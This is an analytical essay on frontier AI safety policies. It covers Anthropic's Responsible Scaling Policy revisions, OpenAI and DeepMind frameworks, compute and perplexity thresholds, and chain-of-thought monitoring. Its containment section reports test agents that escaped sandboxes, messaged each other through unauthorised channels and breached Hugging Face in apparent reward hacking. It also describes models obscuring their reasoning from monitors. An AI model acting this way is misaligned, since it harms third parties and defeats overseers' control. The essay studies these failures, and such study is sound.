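A company's willingness to give up money is better evidence of its motives than its essays. OpenAI paused its most capable models and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and another participant in the LessWrong discussion noted that it had postponed GPT-4 partly to avoid accelerating the race. Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns* reports that in 2024 the two said it was acceptable for safety work to delay releases, and these delays were consistent with that. But a purely commercial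 company might also have shelved a model that misbehaved, because an unreliable product can drive customers away. Anthropic's delay is similarly ambiguous. Its shares rose more than 8% on the day of the announcement, less than two weeks after it went public, which suggests that investors did not expect the delay to cost it much.

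## Capability thresholds as triggers for safeguards

The limits that Amodei and Altman called for in November 2026 would bind every developer. Anthropic had set limits for itself three years earlier, in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), and had already dropped the strictest of them. The policy is unusually easy to study because Anthropic keeps the old versions online and has explained most of its changes.

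### If-then commitments

Anthropic (2026) recalls that language models were essentially chat interfaces in September 2023, when it wrote the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It expected dangerous abilities to emerge quickly but did not know when, so it tied its safeguards to what a model could do rather than to a date.

Anthropic grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Existing models required ASL-2 safeguards. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would have to add the stricter ASL-3 safeguards against misuse and against theft of the model's weights. If those safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would pause development and release. It left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined, and hoped to define them when it knew more about such models.

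The policy depended on several assumptions:

- tests would show when a model had crossed a threshold;
- abilities would grow smoothly enough for regular tests to catch a dangerous model in time;
- other developers would adopt similar policies, and governments would act as the evidence of danger grew;
- governments would be helping by the time the safeguards became too demanding for one company.

The assumption about smooth growth is the easiest to overlook. Version 1.0 required new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is compute adjusted for better training methods. It also required a sixfold buffer, so that testers would see warning signs well before a model became dangerous. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 600 units of effective compute, and the warning threshold is set at 100. A model tested at 99 units passes, but the next test, at 396, detects the warning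 signs before the model reaches 600. The buffer works only if testers can predict how ability grows with effective compute.

In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the buffer, because its methods could not confidently make such predictions. It considered the risk minimal while abilities were improving fairly smoothly. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as one of its limitations that relevant abilities "might change suddenly with scale."

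### From version 1.0 to version 3.3

The table lists the main revisions, drawn from Anthropic's own log and *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI.

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | If-then commitments, with a pause if safeguards are not ready |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Six months between tests instead of three, and a broader exception if rivals lack equivalent safeguards |
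| 2.1 | March 2025 | Two thresholds for automated AI research instead of one, and a new threshold for helping state weapons programmes |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Pause commitment removed, and public goals and regular risk reports added |
| 3.1 to 3.3 | April to May 2026 | Clearer threshold for AI research, new powers over outside review, and a revised threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |

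Some of the early changes loosened a rule that Anthropic had found hard to follow. After completing one set of tests three days late, it doubled the maximum interval between tests to six months so that testers would not have to rush. This explanation is reasonable, since a hurried test can miss what a model can do. Anthropic also found that some tests had omitted basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing before it answered. But the longer interval gives a fast-improving model more time to become dangerous between tests.

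Until version 2.2, the policy had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Holden Karnofsky helped METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, develop the idea of such policies in 2023, and later led the rewrite of Anthropic's. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) says some people had believed the company was trying to stop even its own skilled engineers, with authorised access, from stealing the weights. He thinks that goal was unrealistic in the time available. He may be right, but Anthropic narrowed the commitment in the same month that it first activated ASL-3, just as the commitment took effect.

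The timing of version 3.0 also looks convenient. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower threshold for automated research, the ability to fully do the job of an entry-level, remote researcher at the company, but that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. Crossing the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to make an "affirmative case" that it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing goals of its own. Two weeks later, Anthropic removed that threshold in version 3.0 and kept only a higher one, for AI that compresses two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one.

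Some evidence also counts against the suspicion that Anthropic rewrote the policy to escape this duty. Karnofsky had been pressing for the rewrite since February 2025. Anthropic also no longer trusted the threshold as a trigger, so it had in effect added a safeguard by promising to report on sabotage risk for every frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. It published the report on Opus 4.6 that same day.

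### Ambiguous tests

Anthropic says thresholds were "far more ambiguous than we anticipated." By 2026 its models passed most of the quick biology tests it could run, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the passes weren't strong evidence that the risk was high either. The company supported a large trial in a real laboratory, which also gave ambiguous results. Such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

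An invented example shows how a test can become less useful as models improve. Suppose one new model in five is dangerous, every dangerous model passes a biology test, and 10% of harmless models pass too. A model that passes then has a 71% chance of being dangerous. A few years later, models have learned so much general biology that 80% of harmless ones pass. A model that passes now has only a 24% chance of being dangerous, barely above the 20% chance for an untested model. Failing the test would still rule out danger, but only 16% of models would fail.

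A developer could sensibly add safeguards at 24%, because a biological attack could do enormous harm. Anthropic did something similar when it activated ASL-3 in May 2025 without being sure that the model had crossed the threshold. It is much harder to persuade a government to stop a whole industry on the same evidence. Anthropic could therefore still use the tests to trigger its own precautions, but not to convince outsiders that it was time to act, as it had also intended.

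### Technical and political reasons

Anthropic gave three main reasons for the rewrite. The clearest technical one was that the tests were ambiguous. A political reason was that governments had moved slowly on safety and turned their attention to competitiveness and growth.

The remaining reason, that one company could not meet the higher safeguards alone, is partly technical and partly commercial. Anthropic cites a RAND report on protecting model weights, which found that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. Karnofsky sees no plausible way to protect the weights from state-backed attackers within about two years without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be much the same. A company willing to fall behind its competitors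 might therefore have met some of these standards.

The assumption about security may also have been wrong from the start. The first commenter on Karnofsky's post, who calls himself an amateur in computer security, says he repeatedly told Anthropic employees that they could not make their systems safe from state hackers, and that they dismissed him. In 2023, Karnofsky also thought such security was out of reach if powerful AI came soon. He supported the goal anyway, expecting that companies would object to anything unachievable and eventually "figure something out." In assumption-based planning terms, he had recognised a vulnerable, load-bearing assumption, and the only hedge was a clause that let the company out of its promise.

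It is hard to say whether technical or political problems did more to end the old policy, because each made the other worse. Ambiguous tests would have been enough if governments had been willing to treat powerful models as dangerous until developers proved otherwise, and decisive tests might have made more governments willing. Karnofsky thinks he overestimated both how decisive the tests would be and how willing governments would be. But he also says that the lack of regulation was already well known by 2026 and that the rewrite was mainly meant to correct design flaws. Williams and Freund put more weight on competition. In their summary, Anthropic's main justification was that it would fall behind less responsible developers if it slowed down alone.

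Not every assumption failed. Rivals and governments did follow Anthropic, though mostly by writing policies and disclosing risks, which is much easier than stopping. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months, and Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have followed Anthropic. California, New York and the European Union then began to require developers to publish such frameworks.

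The commitment also led Anthropic to build classifiers to meet ASL-3. These programs check requests and answers and block dangerous content. Karnofsky believes the company would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks (tricks for getting round safeguards) without something like the RSP, because the work needed cooperation from many busy teams. He is unsure whether it was worth the effort. The commenter thinks about ten hours' work can still defeat the safeguards of basically any model, though he says he has thought about the question for only about five hours.

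### The dropped pause commitment

Version 1.0 contained an exception to the pause, but only for an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. Version 2.0 let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones. In Version 3.0, Anthropic instead commits to modest safeguards whatever others do, and to stronger ones if its rivals adopt them or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic presents the rest, including security against state attackers, as recommendations for the whole industry.

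Karnofsky says that a voluntary pause was never a core goal of these policies. He also argues that the commitment distorted Anthropic's judgement. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have forced the company to slow down or stop, so there was "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that it had not. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions, but he felt the pressure. This is a problem for binding rules in general. The earlier example of the corrosion gauge assumed that a company with a binding rule would always read the gauge honestly, but a company has a reason to doubt a high reading if acting on it would do the company serious harm.

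The critics mostly object to how Anthropic had described the promise. The commenter says employees told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic was right to announce the change openly, but says the company broke promises people had relied on and made future agreements between developers and governments harder. Karnofsky partly agrees, saying that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had firmly committed to pausing, and that Anthropic is responsible for that.

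Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to support it on balance. They compare three options: Anthropic could have kept the commitment and actually paused, kept it and used the exception, or dropped it and explained why. They had already thought a pause unlikely, and they prefer the last option because they think being honest about constraints is better than keeping a promise that nobody will follow. This is a good argument for candour, but it depends on the assumption that Anthropic would not have paused, and the critics wanted it to be willing to pause. Williams and Freund also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the new reports, and that a report that the risk is unacceptable will attract far less attention than a pause.

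Karnofsky did not believe any frontier company would pause or slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. OpenAI's pause and Anthropic's postponed training run later in 2026 weaken the claim that a company cannot realistically stop at all. The two decisions do not contradict Karnofsky, since both stops were short and neither company said a capability threshold had required them. Version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy had made clear that the company could still pause whenever it thought fit.

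By November, Amodei wanted Congress to forbid developers from training or deploying more capable systems without matching safeguards (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). His company, Anthropic, had removed a similar rule from its own policy nine months earlier. Anthropic still aimed to match safeguards to capabilities, but it moved from a promise about its own conduct to public reporting, and then to a proposed law for all developers. This shift is consistent with its argument that one company could not do the job alone, but it leaves no developer bound by the old rule unless Congress enacts it.

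### Goals and reports instead of triggers

Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its released models and any internal ones that add significant risk. It also keeps a Frontier Safety Roadmap of dated goals, which it describes as non-binding, and it grades its own progress on them. Karnofsky compares this to a runner who goes faster when trying to beat a personal best than when trying to set a world record.

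Some of the goals were easy, such as launching ambitious research projects on information security. Anthropic had done this by early April, and it then set more detailed goals for the projects. A harder goal was to match, by January 2027, all the outsiders Anthropic pays to find jailbreaks of its chemical and biological safeguards. In February it had "moderate confidence" that it could do this. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it completed the goal on 6 October with an automated system, which it compared with five months of outside attempts on its biological safeguards. This suggests that setting a public goal can lead a company to do difficult work without the threat of a pause. However, Anthropic chose the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result.

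In a second post on the policy, Mowshowitz calls version 3.0 a plan of action rather than a set of commitments. He thinks Anthropic should try to do at least what it says the whole industry ought to do. Anthropic presents its recommendations as what is needed to keep the risk low, so if it does less, it is by its own account not doing enough. Anthropic would agree, and it is supposed to explain the gap between its recommendations and its actions in the Risk Reports.

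The policy still contains thresholds, and Anthropic may recently have reached one. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic activated part of the RSP shortly before it went public in November. Anthropic had warned in its listing documents that it might reach the threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. If it did, the consequences are mild compared with a pause. According to Williams and Freund, version 3.0 then commits Anthropic to pursuing the relevant goals in its Roadmap.

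### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, rated models as low, medium, high or critical risk in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and the model's ability to act on its own. OpenAI would release a model only if the risk was medium or lower after safeguards, and would continue developing it only if the risk was high or lower. Testers therefore had to judge both the danger and the safeguards to arrive at a single rating.

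In April 2025 OpenAI separated the two questions. It kept only the high and critical levels, applied them to a model's abilities, and assessed the safeguards in another report. A model with high ability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with critical ability needs them during development as well. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion under the framework. It said it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that it said so publicly and judged that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. (It rewrote the framework again in 2026, after its agents had escaped from their test environments.)

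Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, uses "critical capability levels," the points at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. The company aimed to run early-warning tests at every sixfold increase in effective compute, so it shared Anthropic's assumption that ability grows predictably between tests. In the February 2025 version, it warned that its adoption of the framework might depend on whether other developers adopted similar measures. That September it added a level for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion. The two companies were studying similar technology, so at least one of them must have based its decision on a judgement about which harms matter or who should deal with them, not just on test results.

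By April 2025, all three companies had adopted an exception that let them reduce their safeguards if their rivals did less. Anthropic drew more criticism in 2026 because people had believed its promise was firmer, and because it removed the promise instead of using the exception.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes what the published policies share, including capability thresholds, security for model weights, and conditions for halting development or release. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) scored 16 companies on promises they had made to the Biden administration, based on what each company had disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was only a little over half. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on the promise to secure model weights.

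These comparisons measure what companies promised and whether they appear to have complied, not whether the reasons for a promise still hold. A company can run every required test even if the tests no longer distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones. It can also break a rule for a trivial reason. Anthropic's 2024 review listed four shortcomings, and a simple count would give tests that were three days late the same weight as the missing sixfold buffer. The delay shows only that testing took longer than planned, whereas the missing buffer shows that nobody knew how to make a prediction the policy relied on. A low security score is also ambiguous, because a company may protect its weights well but disclose little about how.

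### Training compute as a yardstick

Governments needed a simpler trigger than dangerous capabilities, and many chose the amount of compute used in training. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California uses the same figure in its 2025 law on frontier AI. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk".

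A developer can estimate training compute before it starts, which it cannot do with the results of a biology test. For ordinary pretraining, a common approximation is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are mostly the model's weights, and tokens are the small pieces of text it learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens uses about 10²⁵ FLOP, just over the European threshold. A model with four times as many parameters, trained on two and a half times as many tokens, uses about ten times as much compute, which also puts it over the Californian threshold.

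Reasoning models have weakened the technical assumption that training compute is a good guide to what a model can do. A model with 100 billion parameters uses roughly 200 billion FLOP for each token it writes, so a 500-token answer takes about 10¹⁴ FLOP. If the model first writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning, it uses about 100 times as much compute and may solve problems it would otherwise get wrong, although its training compute is the same. California's law counts the compute used for reinforcement learning and other later training, which captures part of this change, but not the compute a model uses when it answers.

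Better training methods cause a similar problem. Suppose the compute needed to reach a given ability falls to a third each year. An ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take 10²⁵ in about two years, so more and more models as capable as those once covered will fall below a fixed threshold. As chips get cheaper, more models well behind the frontier will also cross the threshold.

Compute thresholds remain useful as a first filter for deciding which developers must test their models or publish a safety framework. Errors at this stage are less serious than they would be in a rule for halting development. European officials can also change the threshold, and can apply the same duties to a model below it on other grounds. Lawmakers therefore planned for the assumption behind the threshold to weaken, but these powers help only if someone notices that it has.

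### Perplexity as a yardstick

On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki proposed a different measure, perplexity, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. It indicates how well a model predicts the next token in text kept out of its training. Developers calculate the log-perplexity by averaging the negative logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to each token that actually came next. Lower is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would score about 0.69, using natural logarithms.

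OpenAI published scores for its own models on part of its internal code. The probabilities in the table are converted from those scores, again using natural logarithms, and each is a geometric average.

| Model or stage | Log-perplexity | Average probability of the correct token | Associated abilities, according to Pachocki |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Productive use of written reasoning |
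| Recent models | Below 0.8 | More than 45% | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A model tested on open mathematical problems | 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results |
| Expected next | 0.68–0.70 | About 50% | Unknown |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross it until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Exame (2026) notes that the 0.68 to 0.70 range is his extrapolation, not a proposed limit. He did not specify a limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

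If a developer finds a training method that gets the same result with a tenth of the compute, measuring compute will understate the model's capability, but its perplexity will still show how good it is. A METR employee who writes as Tenobrus made this point in a personal capacity, in a comment quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. He was not sure perplexity was exactly the right measure, but thought it much better than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency.

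A limit based only on perplexity does not account for written reasoning, which Pachocki acknowledges greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's graph as showing that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in pretraining, although they came out almost three years apart. On that reading, nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from later training and reasoning, and a perplexity limit set slightly below GPT-4's score might have missed most of it.

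Pachocki admits three other weaknesses. Developers use different training data and test sets, so their scores are not directly comparable. PYMNTS reports the same objection from Microsoft's head of AI. Perplexity also does not correspond directly to any task people care about. Finally, nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach, since some text is impossible to predict, so equal drops in the score could reflect very different gains in ability. If the lowest possible score were 0.60, going from 0.99 to 0.91 would remove about a fifth of the avoidable error, while going from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of it.

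OpenAI reported scores on its own code because it relies on those figures most, but it is unlikely to share that code with competitors. A shared limit would need a shared test, which developers would have to keep secret from the people training the models. Otherwise a model could get a low score because the answers were in its training data.

The proposal also reverses the approach of the RSP, which set thresholds with a clear meaning, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic then could not tell whether its models had crossed them. A developer can measure perplexity precisely, but Pachocki says it was not at all clear in advance which abilities would appear at which score, and that he does not know what will appear at 0.70. A perplexity limit could stop developers before their models gain unknown abilities, which a list of known dangers cannot do. But it would be difficult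 to persuade a company to stop at a number when nobody knows which abilities lie beyond it.

Perplexity also does not indicate when it would be safe to continue. Pachocki wants developers to reach a concrete milestone before continuing, and his example is a successor to the monitors that read a model's chain of thought.

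## Containment and readable reasoning

Developers who read a model's chain of thought may catch it planning something harmful, but only if they are reading at the time. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from its test environment and took part in a break-in at another company, and OpenAI had not been monitoring it. OpenAI had largely assumed that models become dangerous only once released, so a closed environment is enough protection until then. Two months later its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that readable reasoning was also becoming less reliable for oversight. Researchers had published a warning about this a year earlier, but OpenAI had mostly left its trust in closed environments unstated. Comparing the two gives a rough test of whether people act sooner on a weakening assumption if someone has written it down.

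### Safeguards tied to release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applied mainly to "deployments." It required staff to test every frontier model the company planned to release, and any agent for internal use that was a substantial advance. Staff would test a model partway through development only if their forecasts suggested a severe risk before release. A model with "high" hacking ability needed security controls during development, but needed safeguards against its own misbehaviour only when staff began using it on a large scale.

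OpenAI explained that its models' limitations had so far made them safe to release, even without safeguards. A weak model in a sandbox, or isolated computing environment, seemed safer still. But to find out what an attacker could get from a model, testers deliberately used a more dangerous version than customers would, one that almost never refused a harmful request and had the best available tools. A cybersecurity test could therefore put a very capable hacking system, without its usual refusals, inside a sandbox that was itself software.

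OpenAI had anticipated this problem. In one entry of a long table, it warned that a model able both to hack and to act for long periods without direction might bypass sandboxing or monitoring, which could compromise OpenAI's ability to manage every other risk. That comes close to describing a load-bearing assumption. But OpenAI listed long-range autonomy as a subject for further research and set no threshold for it, and the warning does not seem to have changed how it guarded its tests.

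Other developers also planned to look for dangerous abilities before release. METR found that three early policies typically called for tests before deployment, during training and after deployment. However, the policies focused more on finding dangers early than on protecting people during the search. As late as May 2026, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European law, covered released models but internal ones only "in some cases." *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already proposed a broader approach, in which developers would explain why a system was safe enough to develop, which included training, as well as to deploy.

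### The July incidents

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), several models in internal cybersecurity tests bypassed the controls isolating them from the internet. They communicated through unauthorised channels and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems, then systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The main model involved was an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, running with reduced safeguards.

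Two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test was scored, so the incident resembles reward hacking more than an attempt to do harm, though this made little difference to Hugging Face. Pachocki says the agents did not try to manipulate people into helping them. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the two groups to examine only 7 to 13 July, so their analysis cannot show how well the company handled earlier signs.

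The behaviour had emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months before the break-in, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that models were breaking out of their test environments. The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* adds that OpenAI's agents had taken over a disused German wiki in the spring. OpenAI knew about this but did not disclose it, later explaining that it was not a security incident. An agent acting on an outside website without permission should have raised doubts about containment, even if OpenAI was right not to call it a security incident.

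OpenAI concluded in its technical report that the safeguards it uses for customers would have identified the July activity as unsafe. It had not applied them to the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do, according to Pachocki's account in Constantin (2026), *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI monitored its products more closely than some of its experiments, which made sense only if the experiments could not reach anyone.

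After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic said it had found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during tests, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the tests, which went back to April, were misconfigured and involved three models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's test environment had not been properly closed, whereas OpenAI's agents overcame controls that were supposed to hold them. Both companies had relied on the environment for containment, and Anthropic reported the breaches up to three months after the earliest test.

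Two leading developers made similar mistakes within a few months, which suggests that the assumption was common in the industry. These mistakes don't show that better models had made containment hopeless, because OpenAI might have prevented the break-in by acting on the warnings, and an organisation that ignores warnings will have accidents with any technology. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but the company says the team remains. The dispute makes it harder to judge how much of the failure was organisational.

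### New safeguards for training

OpenAI's immediate response was to stop running its frontier models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then decided case by case which workloads could resume. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), OpenAI acknowledged that it had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every test or training run in which models used tools.

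The new monitoring does cover them, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Small classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful systems, which examine the model's actions and whatever reasoning is available. If staff receive a top-priority alert and cannot confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are supposed to pause the work. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute a model uses to produce its outputs. A company is unlikely to use that much extra compute just for appearances, although OpenAI also needed to regain control of its own network.

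OpenAI replayed the recorded July activity to see whether its new monitoring system would have caught it. In the replay, the alert came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the designers already knew what they were looking for. An incident on 20 September was a better test. The sandbox failed again, and a model in training got limited access to the internet. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

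The written policy has changed more slowly. OpenAI announced in August that it would rewrite the Preparedness Framework, but it does not seem to have published a new version by the end of November. In the 2025 version, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached "critical" ability. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated GPT-6 Astra critical for cybersecurity under the existing framework.

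The 2025 framework also called for a halt to development until OpenAI had specified safeguards strict enough for a critical model. OpenAI paused much of its work on Astra and set stricter requirements. Amelia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, said that staff would have to wait until the requirements were met, however long that took, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. OpenAI therefore seems to have followed much of the rule. But it wrote the requirements for a critical model when it already had one and wanted to release it, which is when a company is most tempted to require only what it can meet.

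On 28 September, OpenAI extended the idea of a safety case to training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star," because AI is harder to analyse than an aircraft or a nuclear plant. The guidelines cover alignment, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists some of them, including attacking one's own sandboxes to find gaps, keeping records that agents cannot alter, and limiting how often a model may recognise that it is in a test.

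A list of good practices becomes a safety case only when it comes with an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties safety cases to deployment in a given context. Training makes the argument difficult. An inspection leaves an aircraft much the same, but a training run is meant to change the model, so a safety case written at the start concerns a system that does not exist yet. Developers would have to set limits on how far the model may change before they stop training and argue the case again.

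By November OpenAI had explicitly given up the assumption about closed environments. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* describes four layers of protection: alignment, sandboxing, safeguards that block actions, and monitoring. OpenAI applies them during research, internal use and public release. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, OpenAI said the Hugging Face incident showed that it could not rely on sandboxing alone. The sandbox matters most during research, when models no longer have access to the live internet. Once employees start using a model, they connect it to websites, internal messages and code, so the company has to rely more on the other layers. It has built a central control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

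### Why people can read a model's reasoning

Monitoring works best if people or other AI systems can understand what a model is thinking. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explained why this is possible and why it might not last. Roughly 40 researchers wrote it, including Pachocki and others from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

Their argument begins with the transformer, the design behind nearly all frontier models. A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, and information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. To send a result back to an early layer, the model has to write it down as a token and read it again. Suppose a model has 100 layers and can do one step of reasoning in each. A problem with 1,000 steps, each depending on the one before, then requires at least ten passes through the model, with intermediate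 results written as tokens between them. For hard enough problems, the model therefore has to use its chain of thought as working memory.

Models usually write this working memory in ordinary language because they learned from human text. If developers reward only the final result, training also puts little pressure on models to disguise it. Models planning to cheat have written phrases such as "Let's hack" in their chains of thought.

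Korbak and colleagues distinguish reasoning that a model has to write down from reasoning that it writes down out of habit. A monitor can catch misbehaviour in either. But if a model can do something harmful without writing anything, a harmless-looking chain of thought is poor evidence that the model is safe. They also describe four developments that could make reasoning harder to read:

- much more reinforcement learning, which could let the reasoning drift away from ordinary language;
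- training that directly rewards reasoning for being short, tidy or inoffensive;
- indirect pressure, for instance when rewards for pleasing answers also shape the reasoning that produced them;
- new designs that let models reason at length without writing words.

They recommended that developers measure how well people can monitor each model, publish the results, and consider them when deciding whether to train or release it. If monitoring became harder during training, for example, a developer might go back to an earlier version. They also asked when the method would be dependable enough to serve as "a load-bearing safety measure," but did not claim to know.

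Other researchers soon tried to make the warning more precise. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposed easy-to-run measures of whether a reader can follow the reasoning and whether it covers what the model needed to reach its answer. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) linked its assumptions to prediction markets, where people can bet on whether those assumptions will hold. The markets are signposts in the planners' sense, and because they are public, no single company can quietly stop tracking the assumptions.

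### Pachocki's warning

In his essay of 6 September 2026, Pachocki calls chain-of-thought monitoring OpenAI's "primary bet" for checking whether its alignment methods work. He reports that, according to the company's evaluations, its ability to rely on this monitoring is "progressively diminishing." He gives three causes, all of which Korbak and colleagues had anticipated.

| Cause in 2026, according to Pachocki | Warning in 2025 |
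|---|---|
| Models mix reasoning with messages to people, other AIs and tools, many of which developers have to supervise | Rewards for a model's outputs can also shape its reasoning |
| Models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning | Future models might deliberately obscure their reasoning |
| Models can do more without writing any reasoning | Fewer tasks will require written reasoning |

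The 2025 paper looks impressive on this evidence, but it listed so many ways monitoring could fail that some were likely to happen. Only the first cause in the table is one of its four main routes, and the other two come from its limitations section. Pachocki's essay gives no figures, so a reader cannot tell whether monitoring has become slightly worse or nearly useless.

OpenAI is keeping the method. Pachocki says it is still critical for studying Astra and similar models, and that the company has tried to maintain its rule against supervising the reasoning process. In its September guidelines, OpenAI also recommends that automated graders not see a model's reasoning. Pachocki hopes to make reasoning easier to monitor again, and to combine this with monitors trained to use a model's internal activity directly. By November he was suggesting that a successor to today's monitors might be a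 condition for going past the perplexity limit he had proposed.

Such a successor would be less affected if models wrote down less of their reasoning, but it would be harder to check. A person can read a suspicious sentence and judge whether the monitor was right to flag it, whereas internal activity consists of numbers that people can only partly interpret. Korbak and colleagues thought that reliable oversight based on a model's internal workings would require research breakthroughs. OpenAI already uses some of this approach in its activity classifiers, but these raise alarms for other systems to investigate and do not explain what a model is trying to do.

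Pachocki's warning also weakens his claim that Astra is much better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. The claim may be true, but he also says that OpenAI has no satisfactory theory of how models generalise and has to test alignment by observation. If one of its main ways of observing models is getting worse, the company should be less confident in the results.

### Objections to OpenAI's choices

OpenAI has hidden its models' full reasoning from users since o1-preview, its first reasoning model. Pachocki defends this against the objection that it prevents outsiders from noticing problems. He says the company did it mainly because, if customers could read everything, OpenAI would soon want to train models not to write anything embarrassing, and the models might learn to conceal what monitors need to see. He admits that OpenAI also wanted to stop rivals from training their own models on the reasoning.

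His main reason is plausible. Korbak and colleagues raised the same concern, though they declined to recommend either showing or hiding the reasoning. But this concern justifies hiding the reasoning only from people whose complaints would influence training. Independent researchers could still read it under an agreement, as METR and Redwood's work on the July incident suggests.

A more serious criticism concerns the design of the models themselves. In *An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls Astra's lack of monitorability alarming. He adds that leaks about changes to OpenAI's architecture briefly made the situation look even worse than it was, and that Pachocki hurried to correct misunderstandings that might start a race to the bottom. If rivals believed that OpenAI had given up readable reasoning to make its models more capable, they might do the same.

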